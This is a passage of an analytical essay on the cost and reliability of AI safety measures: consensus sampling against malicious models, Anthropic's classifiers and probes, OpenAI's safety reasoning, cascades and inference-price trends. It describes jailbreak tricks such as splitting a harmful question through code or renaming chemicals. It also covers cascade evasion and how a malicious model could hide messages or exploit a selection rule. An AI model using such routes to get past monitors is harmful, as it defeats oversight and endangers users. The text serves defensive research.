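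The system could also estimate the sum by drawing several lines of reasoning from each model and averaging the results. Drawing ten from each of three models would cost about $5.40 at Opus 5.5's rates, or 27 times the price of the original request, although the system could reuse them for every candidate answer. The estimate would still be rough, because if one line of reasoning in a hundred leads to the answer, ten draws miss it about 90% of the time.

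These problems mostly disappear when the answer is very short. For a yes-or-no decision, the system can estimate each model's probability of answering yes by counting how often it does so, and the overlap between the models' answer distributions is exactly how much they agree. The method may also work well for chemical formulas and factual identifications, even when nobody knows the possible answers in advance.

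Access is another obstacle. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2026) notes that many services don't let customers see the probabilities. A provider could run consensus sampling on its own models, but those models probably share much of their training and therefore many weaknesses. An outside customer who wants models from several companies would mostly have to use open ones.

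### Proposals for raising the overlap

An appendix to the consensus sampling paper suggests ways to make models agree more. The simplest is to run one model under several system instructions, each meant to prevent a different kind of harm. The versions' answers would overlap heavily, but a flaw in the shared model would affect all of them.

The more ambitious proposals steer every model towards one standard way of answering. They rely on a small model that is too weak to hide messages or plant subtle flaws. Several large models could each write a short hint, and the small model would write the answer from a hint. The large models could also check the small model's answer, or developers could train large models to stay close to the small model's style.

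The hint proposal suits reasoning models unusually well. Once the hints exist, the small model can compute the probability of an answer under each hint directly, without summing over hidden reasoning. The small model's extra attempts would also be nearly free. Most of the cost would come from the hints, since each large model has to reason before it writes one. If three models priced like Opus 5.5 each used 9,000 reasoning tokens and wrote a 50-token hint, the hints would cost about 57 cents, or 2.9 times as much as the original request. Keeping the hints short also limits how much a malicious model can pass on.

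A small model might be able to use such a hint to write a good mathematical proof that depends on one clever step, but probably not a thousand lines of good code. The appendix suggests these ideas for future research.

### Harms that inspection can't find

Kalai and colleagues accept the cost of running several models because some harms can't be detected in the output. Their examples include the picture with the hidden card number and code with a concealed security hole. No general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program has a harmful side effect, and cryptographers can construct hidden messages that no efficient test distinguishes from ordinary output. A cheaper filter therefore can't replace the extra models, because no filter would catch these harms, however much it cost.

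The argument is sound for harms of this kind, because probabilities provide evidence that isn't in the answer. But the theoretical results describe the worst case, and reviewers and automated tests can find many actual security holes. Anyone who reads instructions for making a weapon can also recognize them. For visible harms, consensus sampling has to be compared with filters on price, and its guarantee isn't much use at failure rates of a few percent.

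The argument also depends on the operator not knowing which models are safe. An operator that knew could use one safe model alone and pay for a single generation. Consensus sampling is worth considering only when the operator trusts most of a group of models but can't identify the bad ones, and when the good ones almost never cause the harm by accident. Ordinary insecure code fails the second condition. If all the models learned the same careless habit from public code, they will assign the careless version a high probability, and the algorithm will accept it.

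The method works best on short outputs, where a malicious model has the least room to hide anything. A long program leaves thousands of small choices open, which gives a malicious model room to conceal something but also gives two honest models room to differ. The method could still be valuable for short answers with serious consequences, such as whether to approve a payment or which compound to synthesise, where a wrong answer may look normal.

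### Replacing abstention with an answer

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, which first appeared in December 2025, introduces reliable consensus sampling, a variant that never abstains. Cui and colleagues argue that a system used for ordinary work in medicine or programming can't keep abstaining.

The first R rounds are the same as before, except that the system keeps every rejected answer along with its acceptance probability. If all R rounds fail, the system enters what the paper calls the trace phase. It selects the s rejected answers with the highest acceptance probabilities, or all of them if R is no larger than s. For each of these, it adds up the k − s largest probabilities that the models assigned, then returns the answer with the highest total. This requires no further generations, only arithmetic on numbers the system already has. In simulations, the average delay was about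 8% shorter than for ordinary consensus sampling.

The price is a weaker guarantee. If ρ is the probability that the trace phase returns an unsafe answer, the risk is now at most

R × (average risk of the s safest models) + (1 − Z)^R × ρ

Cui and colleagues show that the second term becomes negligible as R grows, but at the small values of R feasible with reasoning models, it can be far larger than the first. With Z = 0.5 and R = 4, the trace phase handles 6.25% of requests. If a third of its answers are unsafe, the second term is about 2%, compared with four in a million for the first. Reducing (1 − Z)^R to one in a million would take 20 rounds at Z = 0.5 and more than 130 at Z = 0.1. The average number of generations would still be only about two in the first case and ten in the second, but the operator would have to allow for much longer runs.

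A malicious model may also be able to exploit the selection rule. With three models, two of them presumed safe, the total in the last step is just the highest probability, so a malicious model could raise it by giving its own answer a very high probability. The first cut, by acceptance probability, would often remove such an answer, but it removes nothing when there are five models, three of them presumed safe, and R = 3.

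Cui and colleagues ran each experiment 8,000 times. They based the safe models' probabilities on three small Qwen models and simulated the unsafe models by altering those probabilities. They counted an answer as safe if it came from a safe model, without judging its content. The share of requests answered by an unsafe model can be calculated from their averages for safe answers and abstentions.

| Setting | Method | Answer from a safe model | Answer from an unsafe model | No answer |
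| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer than half the models unsafe | Consensus sampling | 20.4% | 7.8% | 71.8% |
| | Reliable consensus sampling | 82.9% | 17.1% | 0% |
| Half the models unsafe | Consensus sampling | 15.8% | 11.7% | 72.5% |
| | Reliable consensus sampling | 81.5% | 18.5% | 0% |
| Unsafe models collude | Consensus sampling | 1.5% | 15.6% | 83.0% |
| | Reliable consensus sampling | 67.9% | 32.1% | 0% |

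The first column of results, which Cui and colleagues report as a large gain in safety, shows a large gain in useful answers, and the answers users receive are more likely to come from a safe model. But the share of all requests answered by an unsafe model roughly doubles in two of the three settings and rises by more than half in the third. An operator that regards abstention as harmless would therefore prefer the original algorithm.

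The measure also overstates both methods' failures. It counts accepting an unsafe model's answer as a failure even when the safe models would have given the same answer and accepting it does no harm.

The paper suggests two compromises. In one, the system flips a coin after R failures and abstains half the time, which halves the second term in the risk limit. In the other, meant for services that hide their probabilities, each model scores how strongly it supports each candidate. That would work with closed reasoning models, but each model would then judge the answer by reading it, so a harm that nobody can find by inspection would pass as easily as it passes a filter.

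## Cheaper safeguards and sampling only the risky requests

When a harm is visible in the text, an operator can have a classifier check the first response instead of generating a second one. Anthropic has published costs for two versions of such a system. The newer one adds so little to the bill that an operator could run it on every request and generate a second response only for the few it flags.

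### Anthropic's classifiers of January 2025

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained two small models to guard a larger one. One read the user's prompt, and the other read the answer as the large model produced it and could stop it partway. Language models generated the training examples from a "constitution", a list of rules about what to permit and what to block. The two small models were mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, single strategies that get a model to answer nearly every question in a dangerous field.

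Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, an increase that was not statistically significant.

The best-known result came from a different version, an early prototype. 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to find a universal jailbreak for it and failed, but it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Anthropic later opened a guarded model to the public for a week, and four people got answers to all eight forbidden questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

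The improved classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of inference. Sharma and colleagues estimated this from list prices and the average length of 1,000 real requests (19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens). At the time, Anthropic charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Sonnet, and $0.80 per million input tokens for Haiku, the small model behind both classifiers. The average request therefore cost 6.7 cents and the classifiers added 1.6 cents, or 23.8%, which matches the published figure to within rounding.

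That percentage doesn't apply to reasoning models. The classifiers' price advantage over sampling comes largely from long outputs. On the long-reasoning request priced earlier (2,000 prompt tokens, 9,000 reasoning tokens and 500 answer tokens), the same classifiers at the same prices would add 1.3% to the cost if they read only the prompt and the visible answer, or 6.2% if they also read the reasoning. On the requests that Sharma and colleagues sampled, a second generation would have added about 22%, slightly less than the classifiers did, with the repeated prompt billed at a tenth of the input rate. A surcharge for storing the prompt could have doubled that.

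### The version of January 2026

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first looked for ways around the older design. Attackers could scatter a harmful question through a piece of code and have the model reassemble it. They could also have the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so that a classifier reading only the answer would miss the harm. The researchers replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. This raised the cost of classification by 50%, which they then reduced in two steps.

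| System | Compute, older design = 100 | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attempts by paid testers | Production traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if flagged | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, classifier if flagged | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

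The table implies an overhead of 0.8% (3.5% of 23.7%), close to the roughly 1% given in Anthropic's post *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The 1% figure appears only in the post and applies to traffic on Claude Opus 4. The paper's system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, a cheaper model, so the same classifiers would be a larger fraction of its cost.

According to the post, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, 87% less than the original. In the paper, 0.05% is the share of all production traffic, including any harmful requests, that the system flagged during a month-long trial in December 2025. The 87% comes from comparing this with the earlier figure of 0.38 percentage points, which was an increase over an unguarded model's refusals and came from a different sample. When Cunningham and colleagues measured the older design themselves, it refused 0.073% of traffic, so the like-for-like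 reduction is about a third.

The gain in robustness is less certain than the saving. If the newest system were as easy to break as the oldest, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and would find one or none about 12% of the time. The researchers also changed the bounty and half of the test questions between campaigns. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in 1,736 hours, though experts working outside the bounty program found some for the version with two classifiers. Still, these results give no evidence that cutting the compute by a factor of 40 weakened the system.

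### Why probes cost almost nothing

To produce a token, a model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, at each layer. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results, and a high total indicates harmful content. Because the model computes the activations anyway, the weighted sum is the only extra work. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, the sum takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

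A separate classifier also has to read the prompt again. For the earlier agent step with 100,000 tokens of context, this can cost more than a second generation, because the context and answer together exceed the length above which Claude Haiku 5.5 is billed at five times its usual rate. A probe on the agent's own model avoids the cost of rereading because that model has already processed the text.

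It is hard to train a probe to work while the answer is still being written, because each label applies to a whole exchange. A harmful exchange may open with a hundred harmless tokens, and simple training would teach the probe to flag those too. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave the most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most harmful. They also averaged its scores over 16 consecutive tokens so that one odd token couldn't block an answer.

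On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak exchanges, the probe outperformed the smaller of two separate classifiers and almost matched the larger one, based on Claude Haiku 4.5. But it also flagged more harmless science questions, so it is better suited to selecting exchanges for a classifier to check than to refusing requests itself. In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a Haiku 4.5 classifier. Their scores are then combined, with 55% of the weight on the probe. The combination works better than either alone because a probe and a classifier make fewer of the same mistakes than two classifiers do.

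Anthropic argues that probes are hard to fool because an attacker has less control over a model's activations than over its answers. But an earlier paper by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, warns that probes might hold up worse under direct attack because they are part of the model under attack. The 2026 testers attacked only the combined system, so their results don't settle the question.

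Only a provider, or someone running an open model, can use a probe. An outside customer has to pay for a separate classifier, but for reasoning models the difference in cost is small. The prompt and visible answer of the long-reasoning request total only 2,500 tokens, so Haiku 5.5 can classify them at its usual rate of $0.10 per million tokens, for about 0.025 cents, or 0.13% of the 19.8-cent bill.

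### OpenAI's safety reasoning

OpenAI uses a more expensive check for some content. Its Safety Reasoner is a reasoning model that reads the content alongside a written policy and works out whether the content breaks it. OpenAI can revise the policy without retraining the model, but every check uses reasoning tokens. In *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), OpenAI stated that safety reasoning had used as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches.

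The 16% figure is a peak. OpenAI often starts a launch with stricter policies and relatively heavy checking, then adjusts the policies as it learns more about the risks. The Safety Reasoner also checks images and video step by step during generation, so the 16% may not come from text at all.

At list prices, the cost of checking text is of a similar order of magnitude. If Claude Opus 5.5 judged each long-reasoning answer and used 2,000 reasoning tokens to do so, each check would cost five cents, or about 25% of the original bill. OpenAI limits this expense by using small, fast classifiers to select what the Safety Reasoner checks in fields such as biology and self-harm. If Opus 5.5 judged only 5.5% of requests, the share that Anthropic's probe escalates, the average increase in the bill would fall from 25% to 1.4%.

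### A common basis

OpenAI's figure is a share of the total, whereas Anthropic's is an addition to the cost of the guarded model. A safeguard that takes a share x of the total adds x / (1 − x) to everything else, so a 16% share adds about 19%.

| Safeguard | Added to the cost of everything else | Where the figure applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 | 23.7% | Long prompts, short answers |
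| Anthropic's classifiers, 2026 | about 1% | Claude Opus 4 traffic |
| OpenAI's safety reasoning | up to 19% | Peak in some launches |
| Second generation, long-reasoning request | 96% | Opus 5.5 list prices |
| Second generation, agent step with new context | 11% | Opus 5.5 list prices, prompt reused |

The figures come from different models and traffic, so small differences between them mean little. But generating a second response to the long-reasoning request adds about five times as much overhead as OpenAI's peak and nearly a hundred times as much as Anthropic's newer classifiers.

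### The cost of a cascade

A cascade runs a cheap check on every request and an expensive step only on the requests that the check flags. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues calculate its cost as the cheap check plus the flagged fraction times the expensive step. As a fraction of an ordinary request's cost,

added cost = k + e × D

where k is the cost of the cheap check, e is the escalation rate, meaning the share of requests that the check sends on, and D is the cost of the expensive step.

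The published details of Anthropic's systems fit this formula closely. In the version with two classifiers, the first cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. The total was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the cost of running the second classifier on everything. The first stage accounted for 77% of that total, as the paper reports. With a nearly free probe and 5.5% escalation, the total falls to 0.055, which matches the reported eightfold saving. More than half of the saving comes from making the first stage nearly free, and the rest comes from escalating less.

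If the expensive step is generating a second response to the long-reasoning request, D is 0.96. The table uses 0.1% as the cost of a probe, an illustrative figure from Cunningham, Peng and colleagues.

| Escalation rate | Added cost with a probe at 0.1% | Added cost with a check at 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05% | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| 5.5% | 5.4% | 6.3% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 10.6% |

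If 1% of requests are escalated, the second generations add about 1% to the average bill, roughly as much as Anthropic's classifiers do. Ten generations for every flagged request would still add less than 9%. A cascade can therefore use methods that would be far too expensive to run on all traffic.

These figures apply if flagged requests cost the same as others. If flagged requests are three times as long, flagging 1% of requests covers about 3% of the bill, and the added cost roughly triples. Jailbreak prompts are often long, so an operator should measure the escalation rate as a share of spending rather than of requests.

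A cascade can also delay flagged requests. If the check needs only the prompt, both generations can start together. If it needs the answer, the second generation can't start until the first has finished, which would add another 108 seconds in the earlier example of Qwen3-14B on a busy chip. Measurements in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) imply that the check itself takes under 40 milliseconds with a small safety model on an Nvidia B300. OpenAI sometimes runs its Safety Reasoner in the background to avoid delaying the user. It can still intervene afterwards, but by then the user may have read some of the answer.

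### When the first check misses

A risky request that the first check misses gets no benefit from the expensive step. If the check catches a fraction d of the requests that would produce an unsafe answer, and the expensive step fails on a fraction m of those, the fraction of unsafe answers that remains is

(1 − d) + d × m

Suppose 1,000 requests in every million would produce an unsafe answer. The table shows how many still would, depending on how well each stage works.

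| Requests that get the expensive step | Expensive step prevents half | Expensive step prevents 99% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All of them | 500 | 10 |
| Flagged only, check catches 99% | 505 | 20 |
| Flagged only, check catches 90% | 550 | 109 |
| Flagged only, check catches 50% | 750 | 505 |

If a check catches 90% of risky requests, sampling only the requests it flags loses little safety when the expensive step is mediocre. A second generation is mediocre when the same prompts keep failing. But if the expensive step is excellent, the same check leaves eleven times as many unsafe answers as sampling everything would. An operator whose expensive step is strong should therefore spend any further money on improving the check.

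One way to do this is to flag more requests. False alarms matter less in a cascade than in a filter, because they use a little extra compute instead of denying the user an answer. In this example, a 1% escalation rate flags 10,000 requests in a million, and at least nine in ten of those are harmless. Raising the rate to 5.5% would add about 4.3 percentage points to the bill. If that raised the catch rate from 90% to 99%, it would achieve most of what sampling every request could, at a small fraction of the price.

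An average catch rate is less informative against a deliberate attacker. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out that if an attacker gets the weak first model to classify a prompt as harmless, the strong model never checks it. The attacker can then reuse the wording. Their tests used attacks written against other classifiers, so the results don't show how easily someone could find such a wording.

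Anthropic's newer system reduces this weakness by running the probe throughout the answer, so a disguised request that gets past the probe at first may still trigger it once the dangerous content appears. But stopping partway can be too late. Sharma and colleagues cut off answers at the token where their classifier would have stopped them, and 117 answers from about 10,000 jailbreak attempts already contained harmful information.

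An operator could also send a random 1% of unflagged requests to the expensive step. This would add about 1% to the bill and protect almost nobody, but it would help show what the check misses. If the check catches 90% of risky requests, it misses about 100 in every million requests, and a 1% sample would find only about one of them. Collecting ten examples would take about ten million requests.

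### Stopping early and drawing in small batches

If the system has a fixed standard for an acceptable answer, it can stop generating candidates for a flagged request as soon as one meets that standard. Suppose it can draw up to four generations, and each takes 108 seconds and has an independent 50% chance of passing.

| Order of drawing | Average generations | Average wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One at a time | 1.9 | 203 seconds |
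| In pairs | 2.5 | 135 seconds |
| All four at once | 4 | 108 seconds |

In each case, about 6% of requests end without an acceptable answer. Drawing answers in pairs uses over a third fewer generations than drawing all four at once, but the user waits 27 seconds longer on average.

The standard has to rise as the system draws more candidates, because the best score among many is more likely to be high by luck. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, propose a way to set it. They first train a scoring model on comparisons in which the judge may reject every candidate, so that a score above zero means "acceptable" rather than just "better than the others". They then collect scores on hard prompts, for which good answers are rare. If F(t) is the share of those scores at or below t, the threshold t for N candidates satisfies

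F(t)^N = F(0)

This keeps a hard prompt's chance of producing a passing answer the same for N candidates as for one. For example, if 90% of single answers to hard prompts score below zero, the best of two has to reach about the 95th percentile of single-answer scores to pass, and the best of four about the 97th.

Rho and Lee tested the method on film reviews completed by a 270-million-parameter model, counting completions with positive sentiment as acceptable. With ordinary best-of-N, the number of unacceptable completions that the scoring model approved rose from 104 with one candidate to 210 with 32. Using two batches of 16 with raised thresholds reduced that number to 63. A single batch of 32 with a raised threshold might have done about as well, so the reduction is mostly due to the threshold. Leaving the threshold at zero and stopping at the first acceptable completion made the system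 about 22% faster than ordinary best-of-N. This was a toy test with no dangerous content, but the reason for raising the threshold applies to any imperfect safety score.

### Short branches inside the reasoning

A system can save more by sampling only a short stretch of the reasoning. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Guard*, observed that open reasoning models often recognise a malicious request at the start but produce harmful content later in their reasoning. Their method, ReasoningGuard, detects the transition between these stages using the model's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. It then inserts a sentence prompting the model to wait, be responsible and consider whether it should answer at all.

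The model then writes ten short continuations of at most about 25 tokens each. ReasoningGuard keeps the one with the most attention on the inserted sentence, and the model continues reasoning from there. The ten continuations total at most about 250 tokens, which would cost half a cent at Opus 5.5's rates, or 2.5% of the cost of the long-reasoning request. On an 8-billion-weight version of DeepSeek R1, Wang and colleagues found that the average time per generated token increased by about 9%. The effect on the whole bill could be smaller, since a model that refuses may stop sooner.

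The position of the sentence matters. When Wang and colleagues inserted it at the beginning of the reasoning, the model refused many harmless requests. Its score on XSTest, which checks for such refusals, fell from 0.89 to 0.37 on one of two measures and from 0.81 to 0.56 on the other.

ReasoningGuard completes only one answer, so it isn't safety sampling as defined here. It avoids one weakness of redrawing only the answer, which is that the original reasoning stays in place. But it selects a branch by its attention to a reminder, which tests safety only indirectly, and the model could still go wrong in the thousands of tokens that follow. Like probes, the method requires access to the model's internals.

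### Harms that the checks miss

A classifier is trained to detect the harms its developers chose. The constitution for Sharma and colleagues' chemical-weapons classifiers listed creating ransomware and planning a school shooting among the topics to let through, because those classifiers were meant to assess only chemistry. Detecting another kind of harm requires more rules and training examples, and may add false alarms. The 1% overhead therefore provides protection against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, not against unsafe answers in general.

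Attackers can also divide a project into questions that are each harmless. An exchange classifier can connect these questions within one conversation, but not across separate accounts. Generating a second answer wouldn't help there either, since each answer would be acceptable on its own.

These checks can miss ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong drug dose or a careless security flaw, because neither the request nor the answer needs to look suspicious. They also cannot reliably find the concealed messages and deliberately hidden flaws that motivate consensus sampling.

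For harms like these, an operator can escalate requests based on what is at stake rather than how suspicious they look. A cheap check can probably identify code that will handle payments, though it can't detect whether that code contains a hidden flaw. If 1% of requests were in such categories, running the earlier three-model version of consensus sampling on them, at 2.7 times the ordinary cost, would add about 1.7% to the average bill. The models would still have to agree often enough to return an answer.

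## What falling inference prices change

Running the expensive step on only a few requests makes safety sampling affordable at today's prices. An operator could also wait for inference prices to fall further, as they have for years. It is hard to tell how long the wait would be, because published estimates of the decline range from 7% a year to 900-fold a year.

### The multiplier and the dollar cost

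Every term in the cost formula contains a token price, so the multiplier stays the same if all prices fall by the same factor. After a tenfold price cut, the long-reasoning request on Claude Opus 5.5 would still cost 1.96 times as much with a second generation, but the second generation would add 1.9 cents instead of 19.

The comparison with cheaper safeguards doesn't change either. A classifier that costs a hundredth as much as a second generation will still cost a hundredth as much after the cut. An operator with a fixed budget per request would gain, because the money that now buys two generations would buy about twenty. But if the same prompts keep failing, most of those twenty generations would add little safety.

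Cutting input and output prices by different proportions barely changes the multiplier. *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* (2026) gives DeepSeek V4 Pro's official peak prices on 23 September 2026 as $1.32 per million input tokens and $3.96 per million output tokens, so output costs three times as much as input instead of five times. At those prices, the multiplier for the long-reasoning request would be 1.93 even if the second reading of the prompt were free. But one generation would cost only four cents, assuming the same number of tokens, so five would cost about as much as one from Opus 5.5. A buyer who considers DeepSeek's model good enough can already pay these lower prices.

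Shorter reasoning lowers the multiplier because the prompt then makes up more of the bill. If Opus 5.5 used 1,000 reasoning tokens for this request instead of 9,000, the multiplier would fall from 1.96 to 1.80.

### Why the estimates differ

The 900-fold figure comes from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute. It chose scores on six benchmarks and tracked the price per token of the cheapest models that reached each score, using data up to February 2025. The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond fell from $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 to $0.12 in December 2024. The fitted trend for that score is a 40-fold drop per year, and the trends for other scores range from 9-fold to 900-fold per year.

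The steepest trend, a 900-fold price fall in a year, is an extrapolation from seven months of data. It rests on four models released between May and December 2024, with prices falling from $7.50 to $0.12. The measure also ignores how many tokens each model uses, which Epoch AI acknowledges in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) makes the older analysis poor evidence about reasoning models. Epoch AI adds that the analysis is unusually vulnerable to models that have effectively been trained to do well on the benchmark.

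Estimates of the price decline are lower when they account for how many tokens each model uses. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by its prices between April 2024 and October 2025. Among models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost of a given score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. The rate was almost half that when they included all models. It also varied with difficulty. On GPQA Diamond, the cost fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

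Epoch AI returned to the question in September 2026 with *The Plunging Price of Thought*, by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, which also counts tokens. It found the price falling 13-fold a year. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, the cost of a new level of performance falls by about 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter after two years. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* cites an example from the report in which OpenAI's o3 reached a certain score on GPQA Diamond for $0.30 a question in early 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 a question.

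These studies always track the cheapest model that reaches a given score. List prices overall have fallen much more slowly. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, sorted 62 price records from 2020 to 2026 into three tiers and fitted an exponential curve to each. Prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models, while flagship prices showed no clear exponential fall. Even in the mid tier, where the fit is best, the curve explains only 31% of the variation in prices.

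Du defines model tiers partly by price, which can hide falling prices. A flagship costs more than $5 per million input tokens, so a model that becomes cheaper than that may leave the tier. The study's example of a mid-tier path starts with GPT-4 at $30, although the price limits alone would make GPT-4 a flagship. The path ends 25 months later with GPT-4.1 at $2, which means the price halved about every six months.

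Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that models' own list prices fell about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, while the price of a fixed level of capability, estimated by regression, fell about 40% a year. The gap exists because companies rarely cut the price of an existing model. They release a better one at a similar price, so capability gets cheaper in steps. Half of the fall in the price of capability came in two months, February and September 2025, and there was no fall from January to July 2026.

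The 40% figure is for the price per token, and it is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task but couldn't tell from the data whether it had fallen or risen, mainly because the token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 that had to be applied to all the earlier months. The first version of the paper reported a per-task result, which the November revision withdrew. The lack of a per-task result doesn't contradict Epoch AI's 13-fold estimate, since Zhu's task data covered only 14 of the 87 models behind that estimate.

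### How long until two generations cost what one costs now

If the price falls by a factor f each year, the time until two generations cost what one costs now is

ln 2 / ln f years

For f = 5, this is 0.43 years, or 5.2 months. Eight generations take three times as long, because reaching eight requires three doublings and reaching two requires one.

| Source | What stays the same | Yearly fall | Wait for two generations | Wait for eight |
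| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Benchmark score | 13-fold | 3.2 months | 10 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, upper figure | Benchmark score | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 11 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, lower figure | Benchmark score | 5-fold | 5.2 months | 16 months |
| Du, economy models | Price tier | 1.9-fold | 1.10 years | 3.3 years |
| Zhu, regression | Capability, per token | 1.7-fold | 1.4 years | 4.1 years |
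| Du, mid-tier models | Price tier | 1.6-fold | 1.55 years | 4.7 years |
| Zhu, each model's own price | The model | 1.07-fold | 10 years | 30 years |

The calculation assumes that the operator needs no more capability than it has now, that each generation uses the same number of tokens, and that the operator uses the saving to lower its bill instead of moving to a newer, better model. It also leaves out the cached prompt. Including it would shorten the long-reasoning request's wait for two generations by about 3% and its wait for eight by about 2%.

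The waits of a few months apply only if the operator replaces its model with a cheaper one of equal capability. An operator that keeps the same model would wait about ten years. Matching a benchmark score doesn't guarantee equal safety. Epoch AI notes that cheap models are commonly made by training them on the output of a better model, and that models trained heavily this way seem more brittle. If the replacement gives unsafe answers more often, part of the second generation's benefit only offsets that increase. The operator would have to measure the new model's unsafe rate, and how often its failures repeat, before counting the saving.

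A provider that samples its own model benefits from lower prices only if its serving cost falls too. Part of the price decline probably comes from shrinking profit margins, which make tokens cheaper for customers but not for the provider. To isolate technical progress, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open models, where competition should keep margins low, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. They attribute the remaining fall, roughly threefold per year, to better algorithms. At that rate, a provider that keeps its existing chips would wait between seven and eight months for its serving cost to halve.

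### Token growth against price decline

If the number of tokens per request grows by a factor g each year, the wait becomes

ln 2 / (ln f − ln g) years

If token use grows 57% a year, it completely cancels the price decline at Du's mid-tier rate, so waiting does not lower the bill. Raising GPT-5.5's effort from high to xhigh uses about 1.7 times as many tokens, as calculated earlier. That increase cancels 14 months of price decline at the mid-tier rate, but less than three months if prices fall tenfold a year.

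The number of tokens needed for the same level of capability can also fall. Epoch AI compares two models that scored about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens at high effort. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million at low effort. The total cost fell only threefold because GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so a study of token prices alone would have recorded an increase.

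Users have often spent the savings on better results. Gundlach and colleagues found that the average cost of running SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, stayed roughly flat, while that of GPQA Diamond rose. They attribute this to larger models and longer reasoning. Agents may also offset falling prices, because one task can take many requests. Clubic's *L'IA coûte 725 fois moins cher* reports a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the inference cost of an agent-run process could rise more than fivefold by 2028 despite more efficient models. If the forecast is right, the cost of duplicating every step would rise just as fast.

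### Ord and Epoch AI on whether the burden lasts

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has found that the length of the tasks agents can complete has grown exponentially for years. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord points out that these measurements leave out what the work costs.

In related essays, Ord argues that recent progress depends heavily on longer outputs. Developers now train models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. According to Ord, this training helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of more tokens, so customers must buy those tokens to get the benefit. A developer can spread the cost of training over all its users, but it pays for inference on every request.

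Ord also doubts that more training could replace the extra inference. He cites OpenAI's charts for o1, in which a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the model's score on a mathematics contest from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Since training produced about half the gain, matching inference would take two successive hundredfold increases, or 10,000 times as much training.

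Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the burden is real but temporary. If the most optimistic estimates of cost reduction hold, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. Epoch AI also questions the 10,000-fold figure, because OpenAI's charts have few data points and no numbers on the compute axis, and because training methods have probably improved since. It concedes that prices may start to fall more slowly, since models below a certain size probably can't be capable agents, however well developers train them.

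Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disagrees with Ord about the costs themselves. It found that the cost of using an agent, as a share of the cost of paying a person to do the same task, had not risen from one frontier model to the next. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the length of tasks that agents could complete doubled about every three months. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* explains that total cost can be misleading because an agent that does a week's work naturally uses more tokens than one that does an hour's, but may cost no more relative to the work it does.

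On that measure, safety sampling looks cheap even for long tasks. If an agent costs 1/32 of a person's pay, running the whole task twice costs 1/16. The buyer still saves most of the money, although a cheaper safeguard would save more.

### A provider that always serves its newest model

If Ord is right, a provider that always serves its newest model pays more to generate a second output with each release, because each new model needs longer outputs to show its advantage. If Epoch AI is right, the cost of any given capability soon falls, but the provider will have replaced the model by then. Its bill may therefore be much the same either way.

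The evidence on launch prices is mixed. Zhu found that the average list price per token of the models on sale rose by about 7% a year. But Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta* notes that Opus 5.5 costs less than Opus 5, even though Anthropic says Opus 5.5 performs as well as the more powerful Fable 5.1 on many tasks. The table shows what generating a second response to the long-reasoning request would cost under different policies. The last row assumes, for illustration only, that token prices stay flat and the number of tokens grows by 50% a year.

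| Policy | Now | In one year | In two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
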